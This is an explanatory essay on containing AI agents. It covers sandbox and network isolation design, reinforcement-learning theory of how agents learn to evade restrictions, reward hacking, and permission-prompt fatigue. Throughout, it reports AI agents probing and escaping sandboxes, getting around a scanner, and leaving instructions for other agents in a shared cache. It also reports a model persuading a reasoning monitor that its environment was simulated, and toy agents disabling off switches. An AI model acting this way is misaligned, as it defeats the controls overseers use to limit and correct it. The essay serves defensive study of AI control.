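The integrity premise, which rules out tampering with the checks, is fairly easy to satisfy when the model only proposes tool calls, because a call is a piece of text that the scaffold parses. But a script runs on a computer and can attempt anything its account permits, which may include rewriting the checking function. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about denied actions assumes that this function stays as its designers wrote it.

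The shop could put its $50 check in several places:

- In the same container as the refund script, under the same account. The script can then edit the check, the running total it reads, or the log of its decisions.
- In the scaffold outside the container, with the payment password inside. The script can't edit the check, but it can use the password to go around it, so coverage fails instead.
- In a refund service on another machine, which alone holds the password. Even if the script takes over its whole container, it can obtain only refunds that the service allows.

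The last arrangement is by far the strongest, but it assumes that the script can't also take over the refund service. Every request the service accepts gives the script a chance to exploit a bug in the service's code. A service that accepts only an order number and an amount offers few such chances, and one person can probably review all of its code, whereas a kernel accepts hundreds of kinds of request. A general package service also does far more than most agents need, which exposes extra code to them.

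A fresh container for each run protects integrity only if the runs don't share anything they can alter. If the runs can all write to the same service, an agent can leave something there that a later run reads and relies on. OpenAI found that agents it meant to keep apart had communicated, and AISI found agents reusing what an earlier run had left on a public website. A reviewer who examines one container at a time can miss such a channel because it lies outside all of them.

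### Designs that survive one compromised service

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that no single control should be considered fully robust. It previously ran agents in containers with a separately controlled network boundary. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. The aim is that compromising one workload or service "does not, by itself" give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

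One can state this aim as a condition on the network. For each component c, suppose that hostile code controls both the sandbox and c, and let Reach(c) be everything it can then contact. The design survives any single compromise if

internet ∉ Reach(c) for every component c.

A package service with its own internet connection violates this condition, because code that controls the service also has the connection. The operator can satisfy the condition by having a separate system copy approved packages into a store that cannot contact the internet. A single firewall also violates the condition, because c can be the firewall itself, so a second layer is needed. An administrator's account that can reconfigure both layers violates it too. OpenAI is therefore adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

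The condition does not cover two simultaneous compromises. If each layer fails against 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail against one attack in 10,000. But if half of each layer's failures come from a shared flaw, such as a bug in firewall software that both use, both fail against at least one attack in 200. Real attackers succeed more often than these averages, because they can look for the shared flaw. Two layers with the same supplier, settings and administrators may therefore add much less protection than they appear to in a diagram.

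Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the access keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks partners to verify this configuration before every evaluation, a check that would probably have caught the mistake behind the July cases. Before they begin, it wants them to have the model itself try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI similarly plans continuous tests with its own models, because routine changes to a large system can reopen a closed gap.

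Some evaluations still need the internet, and extra layers can't make a permitted connection harmless. AISI now requires staff to justify such access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI and Anthropic are also adding monitors that can block an action while the agent runs. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier cases, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor that reviews models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

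## What a policy learns when its actions are restricted

Developers often apply sandboxes and the other limits described so far during training as well as when the model is in use. The model may then learn to ignore a limit, to work within it, or to look for ways around it. Researchers have worked out which of these to expect from small reinforcement learners, depending on what the training method optimises, but they know much less about language models.

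### Interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a learning robot that a person sometimes has to stop. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and someone then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and a robot that includes the interrupted trips when it estimates this reward will learn to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the outdoor work. A robot that expects to lose reward when someone presses its off switch may also learn to disable the switch.

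In "Safely Interruptible Agents", Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than as an event in the environment. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, a closely related method, has it only after a small change.

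### Actions that another rule can change

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to any rule that changes an agent's actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards:

P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without restrictions, it equals π(a | s). If the support agent proposes a refund of $200 and the program pays $50, the executed action is the $50 refund, and the agent learns from what follows. Shields fit this definition, and so does a damaged motor. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects or simulates the agent before letting it act.

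A training method can create two kinds of incentive to avoid a restriction. An adversarial state incentive favours policies that reach states where the restriction limits them less. For example, if the refund cap doesn't cover vouchers, the support agent might steer customers towards them. An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that don't trigger the restriction. The agent might ask for $50 four times instead of $200 once, or word a request so that a reviewing model approves it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was also a learned model.

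The policy incentive also covers simply obeying the rule. For example, an agent that asks for $50 because the program refuses $51 is avoiding the trigger. Whether this is harmless depends on whether everything the rule permits is safe, which is the adequacy premise.

### Three training objectives in one test

Langlois and Everitt compared training methods in a small test. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation, while completing the task honestly earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. The table shows what each method learned in all of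 its 100 training runs, with the average reward calculated from these rules.

| Training method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using executed actions | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average 1.8.

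Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′. The function P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as it would be without restrictions. In the test, the agent updates its entry for exploiting in reality only when the supervisor happens to let that action through, so the entry settles at 3. The agent therefore values reality at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 and the simulation at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. It chooses reality, the supervisor stops it, and it tries again in the next episode. Bellman optimality creates neither incentive.

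Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. If this is the action that the system executed, the agent learns that choosing reality usually ends in an abort, and values it at 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Choosing the simulation is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the agent prefers the simulation, where nobody checks it. This version of Sarsa creates the state incentive but not the policy incentive, because the agent still assumes that the system will execute whatever it picks in its current state. It therefore tries to exploit the flaw when it lands in reality by chance. If Sarsa instead draws the next action from the agent's own policy, it ignores the supervisor, as Q-learning does. Orseau and Armstrong had used this change to make Sarsa safely interruptible.

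Evolution strategies maximise reward directly, by trying many policies and favouring those that get the most reward. They make no assumptions about how an agent's choices lead to its reward, so their selection reflects anything that affects the total, including the supervisor. They create both incentives, and in the test they produced a policy that is honest only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its failed attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

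Ignoring restrictions has a drawback, however. In another test, a robot can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. A robot trained with Q-learning drinks the whisky because the algorithm doesn't account for the later loss of control, but it leaves its off switch alone. Robots trained with evolution strategies or the Sarsa variant that uses executed actions avoid the whisky but disable the switch.

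### A condition that strict limits break

As in the earlier proofs for Q-learning, convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action, and here the system must execute each action for the attempt to count. Under a strict limit, the system never executes a forbidden action, so the agent never updates that action's Q-value. Whether the agent keeps proposing the action then depends on its initial Q-value.

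Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by letting some interruptions fail. The probability that an interruption works approaches 1, for instance as 1 − 1/log t after t steps. On that schedule, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A refund check that failed 7% of the time would not contain the support agent. The shop can use a check that never fails, but then this proof no longer shows that the agent will learn to ignore the check.

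### From small learners to language models

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. Langlois and Everitt tried the simplest of these, REINFORCE, on one small problem, and it behaved unlike all the other methods. They left a precise description of its behavior to future work. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

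A scaffold records the tool call that the model proposed and returns any refusal as text, so the refusal is an ordinary consequence of the model's output. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it learned from its proposed actions, because the loss of control would then be part of the environment. Training a language model on the total reward from runs in such a scaffold should therefore resemble direct reward maximisation and create both incentives. This is an inference from the theory, and experiments with language models have tested it only indirectly.

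In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of older safety tests. In one test, the visible reward punishes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while a hidden score counts it as unsafe either way. Before training, four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the minimum on both measures. After training, the largest reached about 40 on the visible reward but only about 25 on the hidden score. The models found the shortcut early and settled on it, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. The proofs for small learners assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which these models did not do.

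Çağatan and Zhao did not train models on their off-switch test, although doing so would have been closer to the theory. One large model scored well without this training, but only because it misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, used substantially more exploits than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks with tools. Closing gaps in the environment cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without reducing correct answers.

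Developers can also change the training objective. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each action for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, but not for later results. The paper proves that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, and that this method does not. An agent trained this way would gain nothing in training from disabling its off switch to protect later reward, unless the overseer approved of that step. It could still do harm with a single action.

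### Adapting during a single run

A language model can also adapt to a limit without further training, because refusals enter its context. *KAIJU* (2026) warns that a model that reads why a program blocked its call can rephrase the call or probe for the boundary, so the design it describes returns only a generic failure.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks each tool call against a formal policy. It let no forbidden call through in their tests. Telling the agent which rule it had broken, rather than just refusing the call, reduced repeated blocked calls and raised task success for four of five models. Such explanations can't help an agent get around a check that blocks every harmful call, but if the check only looks for a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row, they show the model what to change.

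More persistent models make weak checks riskier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they met a sandbox limit, whereas a model designed to work for long periods often kept trying. When a scanner blocked it, this model found a way around the scanner and said so openly. The safeguard failed because it relied on each action revealing the model's purpose. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run.

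### Probing that training reinforced

The best evidence from large-scale training comes from OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, published in August 2026. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. During part of that run, the model increasingly probed its environment in out-of-bounds ways, such as searching for hidden files or testing the limits of its tools. OpenAI found this behaviour especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. The model sometimes completed its task this way and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

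This fits the state incentive, since the model earned more by reaching parts of the system where its restrictions no longer stopped it. But OpenAI did not isolate the cause of the rise. Showing that the restrictions contributed to it would require a comparison run on the same tasks with working tools.

Tasks that are impossible within the rules are a particular problem. Suppose a solution earns 1, stopping earns r, and a workaround earns 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Training favours the workaround whenever p > r. If stopping earns nothing, training favours any workaround that has a chance of success. The cybersecurity test that led to the breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through an unauthorised channel.

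OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This raises r in the calculation above. The graders must distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, or the model could learn to give up on work it could have done.

### A hundredfold drop under another scaffold

The more than hundredfold drop Gertler and colleagues cite came from running the same cybersecurity test with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt. In preliminary experiments with the scaffold and prompt of its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall below 1% of the baseline, which used lighter, generic prompts.

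Such a drop is a large change in behaviour, but it shows only that the behaviour is less likely. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in 20% of runs, and the production scaffold reduces this to 0.2%. Over 898 independent runs, one for each task in the test, the chance of at least one attack is still about 83%.

An engineer can test containment by keeping the model's outputs fixed and changing only the scaffold. The engineer would feed the outputs from the worst runs to the production scaffold in an isolated copy of the system and check whether the same harm follows. If it does, the scaffold has made those outputs rarer without limiting their effects.

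OpenAI did something similar with Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI applied the reviewer to records of the breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but missed some. This result is more relevant to containment than the 100-fold drop, because the outputs were fixed. However, the reviewer is itself a learned model.

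A prompt can hide what a model learned in training. In a small experiment, *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models with a prompt that described a loophole in the task, and the models exploited it almost every time. The exploits almost disappeared when the description was removed at test time. A low exploit rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the same model's behavior under another.

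### Persistence under training

Training can find outputs for which a containment claim was already false, but it can't make a true claim false while the program stays the same. The model makes many attempts during training, which reinforces those that earn reward, so exploiting a gap that the developers' tests missed can become part of its usual behaviour.

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach had trained while OpenAI's sandboxes had such a gap. Within days of OpenAI repairing the package service, agents running this model found another gap. Their earlier training may have helped, although a capable model might have found it anyway.

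Developers can try to find the gaps first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a process in which an agent searches coding environments for ways to cheat, the developers tighten access, and the agent searches again. Developers can also penalise the cheating that a monitor detects, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) warns that this risks teaching the policy to evade detection.

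The persistence premise can also fail after training, if a limit that shaped the policy disappears. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, studied filters that replace unsafe actions, much as shields do. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the system executes when the policy proposes a in state s. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent's reward is

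r(s, φ(s, a)),

and the next state also depends on φ(s, a). A perfect filter, like Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, intervenes only when an action could leave the winning region. If such a filter exists and every training episode starts in that region, any learning algorithm stays safe during training. They also proved that the best policy learned this way, when it runs behind the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy.

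The proof covers the policy and the filter together. Suppose the filter turns "drive off the edge" into "brake". Proposing either action leads to the same reward and next state, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer braking. A policy that always proposes driving off the edge can therefore be optimal with the filter but disastrous if the filter is removed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Its method trains robot policies to avoid unnecessary overrides, but the filter relies on learned components and only approximates a perfect one.

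The shop could run into the same problem with its $50 check. If the program silently reduces every larger refund to $50 during training, a request for $5,000 carries no penalty. A habit of making such requests may go unnoticed until someone moves the model to a product without the check. Logging the original requests would reveal the habit earlier. Penalising requests over $50 would discourage it, but would also give the agent another reason to avoid triggering the check, either by obeying the limit or by getting around it.

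## What strict limits cost and who defends them

The persistence premise depends partly on how much useful work a limit blocks, because a limit lasts only as long as people put up with it. If the $50 check keeps the support agent from paying a deserved $80 refund, a member of staff has to pay it. After a few weeks of this, someone may well raise the cap or let the agent ask for exceptions. Many deployed agents ask a person before a risky action, so one can measure the burden by counting the requests.

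### Counting confirmations

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues propose two measures in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). The confirmation load is the total number of tool calls that need a person's approval, counted over the tasks that the agent completes. The completion rate at k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k such calls. Suppose the support agent settles one complaint alone, settles another after two approvals, and fails on a third. Its confirmation load is 2, its completion rate at 0 is one third, and its completion rate at 2 is two thirds.

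They used these measures to test Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, Microsoft's system for labelling data as trusted or secret. FIDES enforces its rules without showing them to its planning model. Prudentia shows the model the rules and labels, and requires it to justify opening a variable that holds untrusted text. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

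The table gives the results on the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Confirmation load | Completed with no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the label checks, the basic agent asked for a third fewer approvals and completed just as many tasks. This makes the earlier FIDES results look better, because they compared an unprotected agent with agents that could not ask for help. Strict rules save work if the unprotected agent has to ask before every consequential call, as many products require. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES is less clear. With o4-mini, Prudentia nearly halved the confirmation load, from 36.8 to 19.2, but completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7%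 for FIDES.

No attack succeeded in these tests, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject any malicious call they were asked to approve. They warn that frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking. Endorsement makes a careless answer more serious, because a user who endorses an email without noticing an injection also marks the injection as trusted.

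### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

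The vendor blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts would therefore help, but even the early rate is far too low to support a guarantee. People may pay more attention to larger decisions, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them.

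Academic studies support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. The study cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. Refusing requests may not be enough either. One interviewee refused several, saw the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still within the intended boundary.

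Anthropic found that experienced users approve an agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt the agent more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who carefully review an agent's code also examine the actions it asks to take.

### How limits loosen

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers bypass the checks altogether with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

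A sandbox offers a better tradeoff. Permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic let the agent work freely inside one that blocked network access by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Hyrax, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic made it the default for most subscription plans in August 2026, and reports that business users who chose it submit about 25% more code changes, though those users may differ from others in ways that explain part of the gain. The classifier improves on a tired human reviewer, but it still let 116 dangerous commands through, and the decision now depends on a learned model.

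Limits can also loosen for reasons other than prompts, such as reliability and compatibility. Anthropic's desktop assistant, Cowork, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop that runs the model out of the virtual machine and kept the code the agent executes inside. It considers the effect on security minimal. It also moved locally installed tool connectors outside, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine still limits the code the agent executes, but it no longer covers everything the agent can do.

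### The case for fixed boundaries

Bhattarai and Vu argue that fixed boundaries are necessary, and support this with a second theorem. If a system uses only the text itself to decide whether it is an instruction or data, an attacker could write text that passes as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. In their proof sketch, the attacker can imitate any feature the model uses to decide. Training changes which imitations work, but it can't give text an unforgeable label of origin.

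The conclusion that an injection has a non-zero chance of success is weak on its own, because an attacker also has a non-zero chance of guessing a 128-bit key. Nobody worries about the key because cryptographers can calculate how small that chance is, but there is no known way to bound the chance that a language model will obey the best possible injection. On one benchmark, Anthropic measured a success rate of about 0.1% for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, but those figures cover only the attacks that people tried.

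Bhattarai and Vu's argument is most convincing when the model has nothing suspicious to detect. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request, and the model sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences relied on a user's instructions reflecting what the user wants, but blocking the connection would have worked regardless.

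Willison (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from practice, preferring fixed sandboxes outside the agent to lists of safe-looking commands. He describes an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported success in about 80% of attempts. The classifier judged commands without knowing what the surrounding files would do. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked its command.

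A boundary must also be implemented securely. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded after tests with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much code to contain a modern agent skilled in cyberattacks. This counts against particular products, and Bhattarai and Vu could answer that their theorem assumes a correctly built check. But agents this skilled make that assumption harder to satisfy.

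### Proposals for safety by structure

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a broader kind of structure called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with bounded time and resources. Developing new services is itself a service. Drexler argued that a growing collection of services could provide general capability without any single agent that pursues long-term goals of its own.

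Developers have since partly adopted this idea. They build systems from specialised agents and fixed workflows, but often use the same general model in every role. Each role is then limited only if the scaffold limits it, and a weakness in the model may appear in every role at once. Competition also favours fewer boundaries, because fixed workflows handle unforeseen requests poorly.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a more exact standard. Its framework combines a world model that describes how an AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. The case for this approach is that people can inspect every assumption, whereas a good test record leaves them guessing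 about situations nobody tested.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed this line of research through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The water-tank shield and Soteria already have the same three parts on a smaller scale, and both work in settings that a person can describe. The shop can model its ledger, but proving that an office assistant's emails do no harm would require a model of how the recipients will react. Better provers wouldn't remove that difficulty, which lies in the world model and the specification.

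### Agents that read what other agents write

In September 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green raised a different doubt in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), where he presents himself mainly as a judge of other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If people's personal assistants did the same through email and shared documents, the conditions would exist for a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, though Green knew of no case outside the laboratory.

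A simple calculation shows why a low success rate may not be enough here. Suppose n other agents read each message from a hijacked agent, and each of them obeys it and passes it on with probability p. The number of hijacked agents tends to grow when

n × p > 1.

If p is 0.1%, a message needs more than 1,000 readers, which a company-wide channel may have. If p is 5%, it needs only 21. These values of p are similar to Anthropic's benchmark figures, which are for a different kind of attack, so they only illustrate the scale.

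Isolation doesn't address this, because such agents are meant to read and write shared text. Each sandbox may work as designed while the adequacy premise fails for the agents as a group. A similar failure affected Cowork, whose network allowlist had to include Anthropic's servers. Its designers assumed that a permitted destination was safe, but those servers also accepted files for other customers' accounts, and an outside researcher showed that data could leave that way. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credentials. CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from bounded authority, which determines what the agent may do there and on whose behalf. CoSAI wants that authority to narrow each time one agent delegates to another.

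Labels partly answer Green. If the program marks everything another agent wrote as untrusted, an instruction in a shared document can't trigger a consequential call without approval. But an agent that works mainly from shared documents would ask for approval constantly, and its user would soon approve requests without reading them.

### Isolation combined with judgement

Developers have mostly responded by combining methods. Anthropic recommends containing the agent through its environment first, then using training and monitoring to steer what the model does within those limits. The best argument for relying partly on the model is that a fixed rule can't tell a helpful email from a harmful one to the same permitted address. That takes judgement, and a person can't read everything.

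O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, measure how far that judgement can be trusted. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they misused what they found far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures applied at deployment cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%, and they also used the test to tune auto mode. A model that started at one third would, with the full reduction, still reach outside in about 1.3% of such cases. The measures are therefore a worthwhile second layer when a sandbox has an undiscovered gap, but they do not replace closing it.

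The layers can also interfere with one another. The virtual machine that confined Cowork's agent also kept out companies' security software. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

Microsoft describes a similar compromise for an agent that maintains cloud services. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review limited the agent's autonomy, while permanent credentials preserved it but increased the risk. The company therefore moved control from the model to the program that runs it.

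### General agents and narrow permissions

The main disagreement is whether an agent general enough to be widely useful can be limited tightly enough for a guarantee. Let A(t) be the set of actions that task t requires. An agent with one fixed set of permissions for all its tasks needs at least

A(t₁) ∪ A(t₂) ∪ … ∪ A(tₙ),

and containment requires every sequence of actions from this union to be harmless. For a support agent that reads one order and refunds up to $50, a designer can check this. An office assistant has to read private mail for one task and write to strangers for another, so the union lets it send private mail to strangers. Forbidding that combination would also block a user who wants to forward a contract to a new lawyer. No fixed set of permissions can separate the two cases, because they differ only in what the user wants. A guarantee for such an agent can cover only effects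 that none of its tasks need, such as deleting the company's backups.

Defenders of strict limits reply that many valuable tasks are narrow, and that a general model can do them one at a time with only the permissions each task needs. Kolluri and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested Prudentia on 84 cases from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents, in which the agent has to comment on a post or upvote it. Across four models, injections diverted a basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, and it needed between one and four approvals per task on average. Prudentia resisted every attack, never asked for approval, and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. This was possible because the user's request alone determined what to do, so the agent never had to open the untrusted posts.

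Commenting and upvoting are very simple jobs, however, and a task's size matters less than whether untrusted text has to determine the next step. "Do what this email asks" is a short request, but it lets the email's author influence the agent's actions. Kolluri and colleagues note that even an agent with perfect foresight would need some confirmations on AgentDojo. Their best result with o3-mini left about 41% of tasks either unfinished or dependent on a person. Nobody has shown what that share would be for ordinary office work.

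Someone also has to set narrow permissions. If a model chooses them from the user's request, the guarantee depends on the model's choice. If users choose them, they have to answer more questions for each new task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies a compromise in which people without a software background write reusable rules about spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. It cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner, who found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approvals and an automated reviewer they can't inspect. They also found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

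The shop can avoid part of this problem by dividing the work. One agent handles refunds with the $50 check and a daily cap, and a more general assistant drafts the staff's emails without access to the payment service. The limit on refunds then holds whatever the assistant does, as long as its drafts can't change the cap and the refund service doesn't accept them as approval for a larger payment.
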